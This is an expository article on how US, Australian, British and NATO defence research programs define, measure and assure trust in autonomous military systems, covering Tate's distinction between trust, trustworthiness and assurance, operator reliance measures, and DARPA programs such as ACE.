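# How defence research programs define, measure and assure trust in autonomous systems

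## The defence programs and the problem they were meant to solve

Trusted autonomy is a field of defence research concerned with when people should rely on machines that choose some of their own actions, and what evidence would justify doing so. "Assured autonomy" is the engineering work of producing that evidence. Both terms spread during the 2010s, as defence research bodies in the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and NATO funded the subject. In *Trusted Autonomy*, Wheeler (2015) still called the term a recent coinage, although Wheeler's employer, Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, had set up a program with that title in 2007.

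The US military already had more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft, about 40% of all its aircraft, according to the *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) by the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice. But people operated the vast majority of the military's unmanned systems by remote control. A remotely flown aircraft needs a crew on the ground and a radio link that an enemy can jam, and it reacts no faster than its crew does. Autonomy could help overcome those limits, and the Board thought its wider adoption depended on trust.

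### Four terms

An autonomous system pursues goals within delegated and bounded authority, without continuous outside control. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for engineers who test American military systems, uses a driverless ground vehicle as its worked example. Someone gives the vehicle a cargo and a destination, and it picks a route, keeps to the road, avoids pedestrians and obeys traffic signals without anyone steering it.

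Official definitions differ on how much choice a machine needs to count as autonomous. In 2016 the Defense Science Board defined an autonomous system as one that has to put together and choose between courses of action, and called a system automated if its rules permit no deviation. Its 2012 definition was looser and included automatic actions. The British Ministry of Defence asks for more than either, requiring a system that can understand "high-level intent and direction", according to *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021). NATO holds that no truly autonomous complex system exists yet and prefers the term "systems with autonomous capabilities". These differences matter because pilots' trust in an automatic landing function gives little reason to expect that they will trust a machine that writes its own plan, yet both results can appear under the heading of trust in autonomy.

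A learning-enabled component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, that engineers train on data instead of programming by hand. In the driverless vehicle, the software that interprets the camera pictures would be one. The route planner might not be, since programmers can write route planning as explicit rules. The term comes from *Assured Autonomy*, a program on verifying learned components run by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The Department of Defense states explicitly that an autonomous system need not contain any learned part. The distinction matters because nobody can read the millions of numbers inside a pedestrian detector and see what it will do, as an engineer can with a written rule about red lights.

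The operating envelope, which the Defense Science Board calls the "envelope of competence", is the range of conditions for which engineers have designed and tested a system. Suppose a vehicle may drive unsupervised only on clear roads. When it detects a construction crew ahead, it pulls over, stops and signals a control room, and a remote operator guides it through before it carries on alone. Ice building up on a wing or an enemy broadcasting false satellite-navigation signals is harder to detect, and a machine that fails to detect such a change will keep operating as if nothing had happened. The Board wanted machines to detect and report when they leave their envelope, but it acknowledged that the boundaries depend on the situation and may move.

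TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, the activities that produce evidence about a system. Verification means checking whether a system meets its written specification, and validation means checking whether that specification was right for the job. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) gives the example of a weapon that must not fire while its turret is turning. An engineer can verify this property with a mathematical proof about the control software. A test crew can also order the weapon to fire during a turn and record what happens, and an analyst then evaluates the recordings. Validation means determining whether a crew under attack is better off with a weapon that will not fire during a turn, which neither the proof nor the recordings can show.

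Autonomy makes all of this harder, partly because there are so many possible situations to test. The Defense Innovation Marketplace, a Pentagon website for industry, lists "state-space explosion" first among the special difficulties. Just thirty conditions that can each be present or absent, such as rain, darkness or a blocked lane, combine in 2³⁰ ways, a little over a billion. At one trial per second, testing every combination would take 34 years. Testers therefore try a sample of situations and have to infer from the results how the system would behave in the rest.

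### Why trust became a research goal

One worry was that commanders would refuse to use autonomous systems that worked. The Defense Science Board complained in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the services were neglecting functions that engineers had already proven: automatic take-off and landing, flying between set waypoints, path planning, and returning to base after losing radio contact. The Board blamed this partly on a lack of trust among commanders and operators, and partly on the word "autonomy", which made some military leaders think of computers taking uncontrolled action.

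The same Defense Science Board study also found that the autonomous technology then in service had bypassed formal testing because it was needed urgently in ongoing wars, and that troops often first learned to use it in combat. An officer's hesitation over an untested machine was therefore reasonable, not a misperception. The Board also blamed poor design and hurried training, and did not separate their effects from that of distrust. Good data on what soldiers think were slow to come. As late as 2021, Krause found research on trust within the armed forces badly underdeveloped, with a survey of Australian officer cadets as a notable exception.

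The opposite worry was that operators would rely on a machine that was wrong. The Defense Science Board linked friendly-fire deaths to new kinds of failure in more autonomous equipment, and cited research on the Patriot air-defence missile, which shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Board also wrote in 2016 that many of the automation-related airliner accidents of the 1990s happened when the crew and the flight computer had different goals, such as when the pilots were trying to stay on the approach path while the computer was commanding a climb. It concluded that too much trust and too little both lead people to misapply a system. A program that only raises trust may therefore do harm, depending on how good the machine is.

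Engineers had traditionally assured a system by following a strict design process and testing the result. DARPA pointed out that the safety standards behind this practice mostly assume a human is in control, and that they also assume the system stops changing once it enters service. A learning-enabled component can break the second assumption by continuing to learn. Even if it stops learning before it enters service, the first assumption is a problem, because human operators had been doing safety work that was not in any standard. Haugh and colleagues note that testers have long relied on the operator's training and common sense. Without an operator, somebody has to specify that common sense, build it into the system and test it. In the Department of Defense's view, responsibility also moves from the user to the people who design, develop and test the machine.

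Civilian industry had automated a good deal by this time, but Australia's chief defence scientist, Alex Zelinsky, explained in the foreword to *Program Tyche* (Scholz, Bolia and colleagues, 2017) why the armed forces could not copy it. Automated container ports and mines keep people out of the working area, and when something breaks, the operators shut the machines down and send in a repair team. Forces in battle cannot stop to do this, and they face an opponent who is trying to make their machines fail, which few commercial designers have to consider.

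These are real problems, but the bodies that funded the research also wanted a particular outcome. Scholz and colleagues wrote that part of their aim was to "get more machines into the fight". The Defense Science Board meant its 2016 recommendations both to build trust and to speed up adoption. Wheeler defined trusted autonomy as a field whose aim is to minimise operator intervention and oversight. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but it does mean that much of the literature treats a user's reluctance as an obstacle to remove, while an outsider might treat it as information about the machine.

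### Who did the research

Eight organisations recur in the public record. Some, like DARPA, mainly pay others to do research, while the Air Force Research Laboratory and its Australian, British and Canadian counterparts employ their own scientists. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit, answers technical questions for the Pentagon under contract. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, by Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, addresses one such question.

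The defence programs are not independent of one another. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Kearns, 2018) shows that an adviser at the Air Force Research Laboratory led the Pentagon-wide group on autonomy research. Australian Defence Magazine reported that a panel including Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) helped to plan the Australian research centre, and arms manufacturers led the centre's first three projects. When these bodies agree on a definition or a method, they may have learned it from each other.

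| Body | Country | Dates | Money | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | United States | Since 1958 | Whole agency: $4.322 billion enacted for fiscal 2026, $5.039 billion requested for 2027 | In Assured Autonomy: safety evidence that engineers keep updating while a learning system is in use |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | United States | Since 1997 | Part of the Air Force research budget | Through the group in Kearns: to advance autonomous systems by assessing research investments and gaps |
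| Institute for Defense Analyses | United States | Since 1956 | Government contracts | In Sparrow and colleagues: ways to assess the quality of machine decisions |
| Defence Science and Technology Group | Australia | Trusted autonomy program from 2007; Program Tyche from July 2015 | A$730 million over ten years for the fund it manages, with trusted autonomy one of nine areas | Autonomous systems that work in contested and complex environments |
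| Trusted Autonomous Systems research centre | Australia | From the late 2010s | A$50 million over seven years | "Trustworthy smart-machine technologies" for defence |
| Dstl | Britain | Since 2001 | Mainly the Ministry of Defence | Science and technology for defence and security |
| Defence Research and Development Canada | Canada | Since 2000 | Department of National Defence | Science and technology for defence and security |
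| Science and Technology Organization | NATO | Since 2012 | Member countries largely pay for their own scientists | Joint research, much of it in task groups |

The sums are hard to compare because DARPA's covers everything from biology to space and the Australian fund's covers eight other subjects. The largest publicly reported British sum is the £33 million for the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Programme, which Krause describes. That money came from UK Research and Innovation, a civilian research funder, rather than from Dstl.

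The way DARPA runs its programs determines what kind of evidence they produce. The agency has six technical offices, whose program managers run a constantly changing set of programs. A manager typically stays for three to five years, and a program lasts about as long. The manager publishes a problem that looks just beyond current capabilities, and universities and companies submit proposals. Several teams usually win contracts to work on the same problem in different ways. Each phase of the work ends with measurable targets, and a team that misses them can lose its funding. In many programs a separate group, often a government laboratory, designs the tests and scores the teams.

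This arrangement lets a reader compare methods without relying on their inventors' claims, because an outside evaluator gives every team the same task. But by the time a method could have spent five years in service, its funding has ended, its program has closed, the manager has left and the teams have moved on to other contracts. DARPA's record therefore includes many demonstrations, prototypes and software tools, but little evidence of how a method performs over time with ordinary crews and ageing equipment.

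Part of the record is also not public. American defence documents carry a letter that specifies who may read them. A means anyone, and other letters restrict a document to, for example, government staff and their contractors. Outsiders can read only the studies that security reviewers have cleared, sometimes after a delay. The Defense Science Board finished collecting information for its 2016 study in August 2015, and reviewers cleared the text in June 2016. Reviewers probably do not withhold results at random. The Board recommended constant "red teaming", in which a group attacks its own side's system to find the weaknesses, and noted that access to expertise in it is often tightly restricted. An enemy would most like to have results on how systems fail under attack, so a good published result is better evidence of how a system performs on a test range than of how it would perform in a war.

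Before accepting any claim from these programs that people can trust a system, a reader needs to know who is trusting what, for which use, and on what evidence. A soldier who has walked beside a driverless vehicle for a week may trust it to brake for people on a dry road after watching it do so. An official who approves five hundred of these vehicles for a country where none has ever driven needs different evidence, and the soldier's confidence provides very little of it.

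## Trust, trustworthiness and assurance: three different things

Military writing often uses "trust" for a soldier's confidence in a vehicle, for the vehicle's dependability and for an official's grounds for approving it. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) gave each meaning its own term. The paper was part of the Institute for Defense Analyses' work for the Pentagon on testing autonomous systems.

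### Tate's definitions

Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. When people use it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well.
2. When people use it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
3. The people who are meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly.

A vehicle could deliver every cargo on time and still force cyclists off the road, so doing the job and avoiding harm need separate tests. Testing for harm is more open-ended, because nobody can list everything a machine should not do. The definition's requirement about correct use is unusual because it ties trustworthiness to particular people. The same vehicle can be more trustworthy with a practised crew than with reservists who are new to it.

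Trust is a person's attitude, and it can change while the machine stays the same. When American Airlines returned the redesigned Boeing 737 Max to service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate points out that the passenger list was irrelevant to regulators but might well have reassured passengers.

Tate calls a system "assured" when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. Whether a system is assured depends on whose trust is needed, how much confidence they require given the risks and benefits, and how much confidence the evidence justifies.

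The confidence an authority requires can exceed the confidence that testing justifies. Suppose an authority wants to be 95% confident that a vehicle fails to brake for a pedestrian less than once in 1,000 encounters. Testers stage 300 encounters, and the vehicle brakes every time. A vehicle that fails once in 100 encounters would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the result justifies 95% confidence only in a failure rate below about 1 in 100. Meeting the authority's requirement would take about 3,000 encounters without a failure. The vehicle may already be good enough, but it is not yet assured for this authority, though it might be for one that accepts more risk. Tests conducted only on dry roads would also justify very little confidence about how the vehicle performs on ice.

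Tate compares the situation to early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could carry. Tate thought developers were close to having trustworthy systems that were held back by a shortage of evidence that they were trustworthy. This claim is hard to check because Tate names no such system, and anyone who could show that a particular system was trustworthy would already have the missing evidence.

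Justified confidence can also be wrong. A system may pass every reasonable test and then fail in conditions nobody thought to try, in which case it was assured but not trustworthy.

### Testing the distinctions on cases

Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other, which gives four combinations.

| | People trust it | People do not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | A crew lets a dependable vehicle drive and benefits from it | A commander refuses to use a dependable vehicle and loses the benefit |
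| Not trustworthy | A crew likes a faulty vehicle and lets it drive until it hits someone | A crew leaves a faulty vehicle parked, and is right to |

A researcher who measured only trust would count the popular, faulty vehicle as a success and the parked one as a failure. The better goal is calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how dependable a system is. By that standard, the crew that parked the faulty vehicle did well.

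The table's distinction between trust and trustworthiness is less clear when a dependable system's own operators distrust it. Suppose an alarm is always right but sounds so often that crews switch it off. Under Tate's definition the alarm is not trustworthy, because its intended users do not dependably use it correctly. That seems fair, since an alarm doesn't protect a crew that has switched it off, and it stops the manufacturer from simply blaming the crew. But a crew's unfounded prejudice can also count against a good machine. The requirement about correct use makes trustworthiness depend partly on trust, which Tate wanted to keep separate. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to find out why operators switched the system off.

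Tate gives the example of a car that drives itself for hours and then suddenly needs its driver to take decisive action. Every component may work as designed. The software detects a situation it cannot handle, the warning sounds and the steering responds. But people are very bad at monitoring a task that does not otherwise involve them, as a commentator observed after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Tate concludes that such a car cannot be trustworthy. The driver's agreement to stay alert does not change this if drivers predictably fail to do so, because Tate's definition covers what the intended users will do as well as what the manual tells them to do.

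The mammography example is more troubling because the experiments looked good. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray for a radiologist to check. In controlled experiments, it helped doctors identify cancers. Tate, citing 2015 research by Lehman and colleagues, reports that in clinics it raised costs without improving detection rates, and that some overall patient outcomes were worse. One proposed explanation Tate mentions is the "laboratory effect", in which people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Another possibility is that busy radiologists look less carefully at areas the software has left unmarked. In either case, testing the software alone would not have revealed the problem, and testing it with doctors under artificial conditions did not reveal it either. Defence laboratories that test crews in simulators face the same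 risk.

### What the programs count as success

DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) program funds systems that combine neural networks with explicit logical reasoning. In DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), program manager Alvaro Velasquez informally defined trust as "confidence in an autonomous system's ability to perform an underspecified task". The word "underspecified" is useful because nobody can write down everything a surveillance aircraft should do on a mission, so anyone who sends it out has to be confident about choices that no one specified. Velasquez does not say whose confidence counts.

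ANSR's criteria for a trustworthy system do not mention an operator either. *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, a project page from SRI, a research institute working on the program, lists three criteria. The system must withstand disturbances, including deliberate attacks, have an assurance framework that produces and analyses evidence about safety and risk, and be predictable against some specification. The last criterion is awkward to apply to an underspecified task, but perhaps the specification can set limits, such as airspace the aircraft must never enter, and leave the rest open.

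The program was to end with a fully autonomous surveillance mission in a live exercise, in which the system would have to understand its surroundings and decide how to manoeuvre while staying safe. A team could succeed at all of this without making any commander more willing to use the aircraft. ANSR also counts evidence as part of trustworthiness, so a robust and predictable aircraft with no supporting evidence would fail its criteria. Tate treats evidence separately and would call that aircraft trustworthy but not assured. The difference matters in practice because an aircraft that performs badly needs a redesign, while one that lacks only evidence needs more testing.

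In *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*, which Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group paid to make free to read, Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018) doubted that researchers would ever agree on one precise definition of trust. They argued that trust between two autonomous parties has to run both ways, so the machine must also judge how far to trust the human. The machine might therefore refuse an order, which they called an important requirement for trust when the machine is aware that obeying would violate a critical condition, such as legality. On their account, success would include the machine trusting its operator to the right degree, which is not among Tate's conditions or ANSR's.

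*Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Devitt, 2018), a chapter in the same book, takes a different approach. It defines trustworthiness as a property that "engenders trust" in others, and analyses trust as a function of competence (skills, reliability and experience) and integrity (motives, honesty and character). Devitt does not specify the function, so nobody can calculate a score from it. Under this definition a system succeeds when people come to trust it, which taken alone would favour a persuasive machine over a dependable one. Including reliability partly guards against this. Devitt also suggests that integrity may matter more in the engineers and companies behind a machine than in the machine itself, which seems right for a machine that has no motives to examine.

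Devitt adds that people often rely on systems they do not trust. They accept an app's privacy policy because they want the service, even though they expect the company to sell their data. A soldier ordered to use a machine has even less choice, so heavy use is weak evidence of trust.

These differences in wording still caused problems after Tate's paper. In 2023 the Pentagon established a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) write in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that its purpose was to find methods for assuring the trustworthiness of AI systems. The centre asked the Army weapons laboratory where they work to develop standards for measuring calibrated trust. In a keynote talk, Sablon (2025) described the same centre as a systems engineering approach to "developing trust". If a persuasive briefing makes soldiers more willing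 to use an AI-enabled weapon, it has developed their trust, but the weapon is no more trustworthy than before, and their trust may now be less well calibrated.

### Can engineers build trust in?

Tate objected most strongly to the idea that developers can "build in" trust, and one target was the "Trust V" method. Three engineers at the arms manufacturer Raytheon, Gari Palmer, Anne Selwyn and Dan Zwillinger, proposed it in a chapter of *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Mittu, Sofge and colleagues, 2016).

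Engineers often draw the development of a large system as a V. Down the left side, they break the requirements into specifications for smaller and smaller parts. Up the right side, they test the parts, then the assemblies, then the whole system. Palmer and colleagues add a second V for trust. On the way down, designers put in features that help people trust the system, and on the way up, testers use those features to check it. The method covers eighteen attributes, including reliability, false-alarm rate and the ability to cope with an adversary.

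If a self-driving car alarmed its passengers by suddenly changing lanes, they would probably be relieved if it told them there had been a collision ahead. To make such explanations possible, the designers have to record the reasons behind the car's rules and give the software a way to retrieve them. Palmer and colleagues argue that adding this capability to a finished system would probably cost too much, so they want it in the requirements from the start.

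Palmer and colleagues tried one such feature, called Chatter, on prototype software for detecting swarms of small attack boats. Chatter told operators why the system had changed state and alerted them when incoming data were unusually far from the average. Users said it increased their confidence in the system and that they wanted it. Palmer and colleagues concluded that this validated their claims for the Trust V, but they did not report how many users took part or whether those users made better decisions.

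Tate's argument against building trust in has five steps:

1. Several parties need to trust a system, and for different purposes. A commander decides whether to deploy it, an operator whether to hand it a task, and a legislature whether to pay for it.
2. Evidence that convinces one party may not convince another, because they differ in knowledge, values and tolerance for risk.
3. An operator's trust changes with experience, and outside influences affect it too.
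4. No known design method produces appropriate trust in all these people in advance. Developers have to discover what works by trial and error, together with customers, users and the public.
5. Design and testing therefore cannot produce trust by themselves, in the way that a watchmaker can build accuracy into a watch.

Much of this dispute is about wording. Palmer and colleagues write in a footnote that a system cannot strictly "have trust" and can only be "trustable". They call the development of trust an entirely human activity, and say that a system which has completed their process should be "capable of being trusted after suitable user experience". Tate recognises that "trustable" here means trustworthy, but complains that they then go back to talking about building trust into systems. Tate also accepts that designers have to plan early for how people and machines will work together,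 because later changes to training or screens generally cannot repair a bad arrangement. Both sides could agree that engineers should build in whatever people will need to judge the system.

They would still disagree about step 4. The Trust V depends on developers being able to choose suitable methods from a toolbox, after negotiating with customers and users. Tate thinks that no method in the toolbox can reliably produce appropriate trust, and that the "negotiation" would often be a long series of experiments. Confidence rose in the Chatter trial, but the trial did not show that it rose for good reasons, so it does not refute Tate's view. Palmer and colleagues say they want operators to trust a system neither too little nor too much. Yet they also propose treating fewer operator overrides as a sign of growing trust, and overrides would also fall if operators had stopped paying attention.

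The choice of words has some effect on the engineering. A team that sets out to build trust can stop once users report more confidence, but one that sets out to help users judge the system also has to check whether they step in more often when it is wrong. Step 4 is a claim about what designers knew how to do in 2021, and a method that reliably passed this check across different groups of people would be evidence against it.

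### Trusting a system that nobody can see into

Features like Chatter require a system to give reasons an operator can understand. Large neural networks often cannot do this reliably. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that people can trust such systems anyway, because trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency. People trust one another without seeing into each other's minds, and an experienced tank commander can sense that something is wrong with a vehicle before being able to say what.

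Wood bases the proposed role on the military dog handler. A dog is opaque and sometimes disobeys, but a handler who works with it long enough learns when it is likely to misbehave. Wood wants armed forces to treat people who work with opaque AI as "handlers" instead of users. Handlers would join while engineers were still training the system, learn what data it was trained on, watch it make mistakes and try to trick it. In the field, they would decide whether it was safe and lawful to use the system, and would answer for the results. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining.

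This would give armed forces a practical way to work on Tate's requirement that the intended people use a system correctly. But it conflicts with a common way of buying equipment, in which the crew first works with the machine after its development is finished. Wood thinks a force that buys a trained AI can't expect to use it well, just as a stranger who buys a trained dog can't expect it to obey.

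The argument is weakest where it moves from familiarity to good judgement. Wood notes that owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about animal behaviour. This is evidence that familiarity increases trust, but the psychologist may be right. Wood acknowledges in a footnote that owners are not always as good at predicting what their animals will do, and that some technical knowledge is also necessary.

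Familiarity is least useful for rare failures. If a system fails once in 1,000 runs, a handler who has watched 300 runs has about a 74% chance of never having seen it fail (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). A software update can also change the system overnight, and the handler's instincts will then be based on the old version.

Wood discusses other differences between machines and dogs. The same faulty program may control many vehicles at once, and a single mistake is more likely to indicate a wider defect. Machines also fail because of corrupted training data or electronic attack, which may not produce the signs of fear or frenzy that a dog handler watches for.

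Handlers may also become too attached. Wood repeats a news story about a bomb-disposal soldier who brought in a damaged robot with tears in his eyes and asked the repair shop to put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot, even though robots are sent partly to keep soldiers out of such danger. Wood suggests that handlers train with a program which engineers then install in a replaceable vehicle, so that handlers can lose the vehicle but keep the familiar partner. This might work, though the soldiers in the story seem to have been attached to the physical robot.

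Wood calls the proposal a sketch and reports no trial of it. Researchers could test it by giving the same system to two groups of operators, only one of which had helped train it. They would count how often each group stopped the system when it was about to make a mistake and when it was not.

Even a good result would not turn a handler's gut feeling into assurance, because the official approving the system cannot inspect that feeling. But the official could use the results of such a trial and approve the system only for handlers who had completed the same training.

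## Trust as reliance: measuring how operators use a system

An official can take months to review test results before approving a system, but an operator in a cockpit or a missile battery may have seconds to decide whether to accept what it proposes. Much of the defence research on trust concerns the operator's decision. This research usually starts from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The US Army researchers Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) use this definition in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, as does Taylor (2022) in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a briefing from SoarTech, a company that studied pilots' trust for DARPA. Reliance is what the operator does as a result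 of that trust.

An operator whose trust is badly calibrated can make two kinds of error, which Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave their standard names in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is not relying on it when one should. Taylor attributes misuse to over-trust and disuse to under-trust.

Taylor makes "should" precise with a test that Okamura and Yamada published in 2020. It compares the machine's chance of success, the operator's chance when working by hand, and the operator's estimate of the machine's chance. Suppose a gunner identifies 85% of aircraft correctly and the machine 80%. A gunner who believes the machine gets 90% right will defer to it and do worse, which is over-trust. A gunner who believes it gets 82% right is also mistaken, but will still do the job by hand, so the mistake doesn't affect the result. Under-trust occurs when the machine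 is better but the operator believes otherwise.

### The Patriot losses

The Patriot friendly-fire losses of 2003 are the standard military example of misuse. The crew of a Patriot battery was supposed to supervise the weapon. *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* attributes the losses to excess trust, which in effect made the weapon fully autonomous. The article lists other problems that analysts have found in friendly-fire incidents involving air-defence systems: operators did not understand the system well, were poorly trained, had little time to deliberate and were under the pressure of combat.

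The case is hard because all of these causes can produce the same behaviour. One operator might let the missile launch because the machine seems reliable. Another might have doubts, but no other information and only seconds to act. A third might have learned in training not to override the software. Only the first clearly trusts the machine too much, and a display that lowered that operator's trust would do little to help the other two. The Defense Science Board's inquiry, published in 2005, found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that its operators had been taught to trust the software. The Army had given them that training, so it is odd to blame the crews for "excess trust".

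The inquiry also noted that a largely automatic procedure would be needed against a heavy missile attack, because a crew that checked every target would be too slow. Relying on the same procedure is dangerous when most of the aircraft overhead are friendly. An operator's trust therefore has to match how well the system performs in the current situation, and its average performance may be a poor guide to that.

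### Asking operators

The easiest way to measure trust is with a questionnaire. In 2000, Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published one of the most widely used. It has twelve statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", which people rate from 1 to 7. To write it, they collected words that people associate with trust and distrust, had people rate and compare them, and grouped them statistically. This procedure is good evidence that the statements cover what people mean by trust, but not that people with high scores rely on machines more or do so at the right moments.

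The Institute for Defense Analyses later developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test, which has nine statements. Some concern the operator's understanding ("I understand the limitations of the system") and others the machine's performance ("The system performs consistently"). The test's developers tried it on separate military-affiliated and civilian groups, and in both, the answers fell into those two clusters. Separating them is useful because a tester can check an operator's claim to understand the system by asking what its limitations are. In both groups, the scores also predicted people's scores on related questionnaires, but this is evidence only about their opinions.

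Ranes and colleagues compared aviators' stated trust in automation with their use of it. Seventeen active-duty military aviators completed four trials on a computer simulation that required them to do several flying-related tasks at once. They could hand any of four tasks to automation, which was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% in others. Before the trials they answered a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust technology, and after each trial they filled in the Jian checklist.

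Aviators who tended to trust technology gave the automation higher scores on the checklist, but neither questionnaire predicted how much they used it. Use depended more on the task and the workload. Aviators were more likely to switch the automation on for tracking and for managing resources, and more likely to follow a prompt to use it when their workload was high. Task scores rose by about one point with each 10% increase in use. The study had only seventeen participants and could easily have missed a weak relationship between trust and use, so it doesn't show that attitudes are irrelevant. But it suggests that a test team should record what operators do, not just give them the checklist.

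Timing may be part of the problem, since a questionnaire completed after a trial reduces the whole trial to one score. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) collected ratings during the mission instead. Their 28 participants, half military pilots and half people with almost no flying experience, sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. A tablet showed the system's confidence that each radar contact was a real target and not a decoy, and in some missions the experimenters made those figures misleading. Participants could rate their trust from 1 to 5 at any time, and the rating box blinked if they had not done so for 45 seconds.

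Scielzo and Lin concluded that these ratings were informative about trust-related behaviour, such as whether a participant accepts, checks or rejects a recommendation. This result is more favourable to self-reporting than the Army's. However, giving ratings is an extra task for the pilot and would be inappropriate in combat.

Researchers at the University of Melbourne have tried to reduce the number of questions by predicting the answers. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), Williams, Chapman and colleagues used data from 51 people who supervised a team of simulated robots searching for survivors. In the simplest version of their model, a person's next trust level is a weighted sum of their present trust, the system's latest performance and a constant for the environment:

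next trust = a × present trust + b × performance + c

The model uses one set of weights when performance is below a threshold and another when it is above. This lets it represent people who lose trust quickly and regain it slowly, which a single set of weights cannot do. Williams and colleagues also grouped people who responded in similar ways, and suggest that a group's weights might be enough to track a new operator's trust with few questions. But the model estimates what a person would report, so it has the same weaknesses as self-reporting.

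### Watching operators

In an earlier review, Ranes and others rated behavioural measures as the best and most suitable for military aviation. They recommended five:

- whether the operator follows the machine's recommendations
- whether the operator hands over a task that they could do by hand
- whether the operator overrides the machine
- whether the operator leaves it alone, even when it makes mistakes
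- how long the operator takes to respond to a prompt

Researchers can record these measures of use without interrupting anyone, but the measures show whether trust is calibrated only if someone also records when the machine was right. The Trust V's proposed count of overrides has the same limitation, because an hour without an override may only mean that the operator has stopped watching.

Eye tracking gives some information about how operators use a system, because it shows how often they look at its displays. Heart rate and sweating are harder to interpret. Ranes and colleagues left both out of their experiment because these signals measure arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. A fighter pilot's heart may race because the software seems to be making a mistake, or because the aircraft is turning hard with another aircraft behind it. These signals can also be hard to record. Scielzo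 and Lin lost much of the data from their wrist sensors and blamed the simulator's metal shell.

### Calculating reliance

If researchers know which of the machine's outputs were correct, they can calculate two error rates. Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs the operator accepts. Under-reliance is the share of correct outputs the operator rejects.

Suppose a system identifies vehicles in drone pictures and is right in 160 of 200 cases. Two operators each review the same 200 outputs. An operator who rejects an output identifies the vehicle themselves, and each is right 70% of the time when working alone.

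| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 160 | 150 | 120 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Over-reliance | 36/40 = 90% | 4/40 = 10% |
| Under-reliance | 10/160 ≈ 6% | 40/160 = 25% |
| All outputs accepted, of 200 | 186 (93%) | 124 (62%) |
| Correct after own work on the rest | 150 + 0.7 × 14 ≈ 160 | 120 + 0.7 × 76 ≈ 173 |

Operator A accepts more outputs and would probably score higher on a trust questionnaire, but B gets about 13 more cases right. The system would have got 160 right without review, so A's work adds nothing. A hardly distinguishes good outputs from bad ones. Accepting 93% of the outputs at random would let through about 37 of the 40 wrong ones, and A accepted 36. Accepting 62% at random would let through about 25, but B accepted only 4.

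The test that Taylor borrowed gives a different result when applied to the averages. The machine is right 80% of the time and the operators 70%, so by that test nobody can over-trust it, and both operators should accept every answer it gives. That would produce 160 correct answers, 13 fewer than B achieved by judging case by case. The test works better for narrower situations. If the machine is right only half the time in fog, an operator who defers to it there is over-trusting it, however good its overall record.

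B's advantage also depends on the task. The calculation assumes that an operator is still right 70% of the time on rejected cases, which may be too high if those are the hard ones. If the only possible answers are "hostile" and "friendly", rejecting one means choosing the other, so rejecting a correct output always produces an error. A would then finish with 154 correct decisions and B with 156, and both would do worse than the machine alone. The total also treats all errors as equal. In air defence, shooting down a friendly aircraft and letting an enemy missile through are both disasters, but a commander might accept many errors of one kind to avoid a few of the other.

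### Air Combat Evolution

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program (ACE) was an unusually ambitious attempt to measure reliance in conditions close to real use. It began in 2019, and DARPA (2019) gave its aim as increasing "warfighter trust in autonomous combat technology". On the program's web page, *ACE*, DARPA more carefully promises methods to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust". Calibrating trust conflicts with increasing it when pilots trust a system too much.

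The planners wanted a pilot to become a mission commander who chooses targets and strategy while software handles the manoeuvring. They started with dogfighting, the close-range combat that fighter pilots learn early, partly because instructors use it to build trust in the pilots.

The first stage tested skill. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, which ended in August 2020, AI agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against each other. The winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), a briefing by a former ACE manager, credited the win to the agent's superior aiming and decision-making. The result was strong evidence that software could win a simulated dogfight, but it did not test trust, because the pilot was the agent's opponent and did not have to rely on it.

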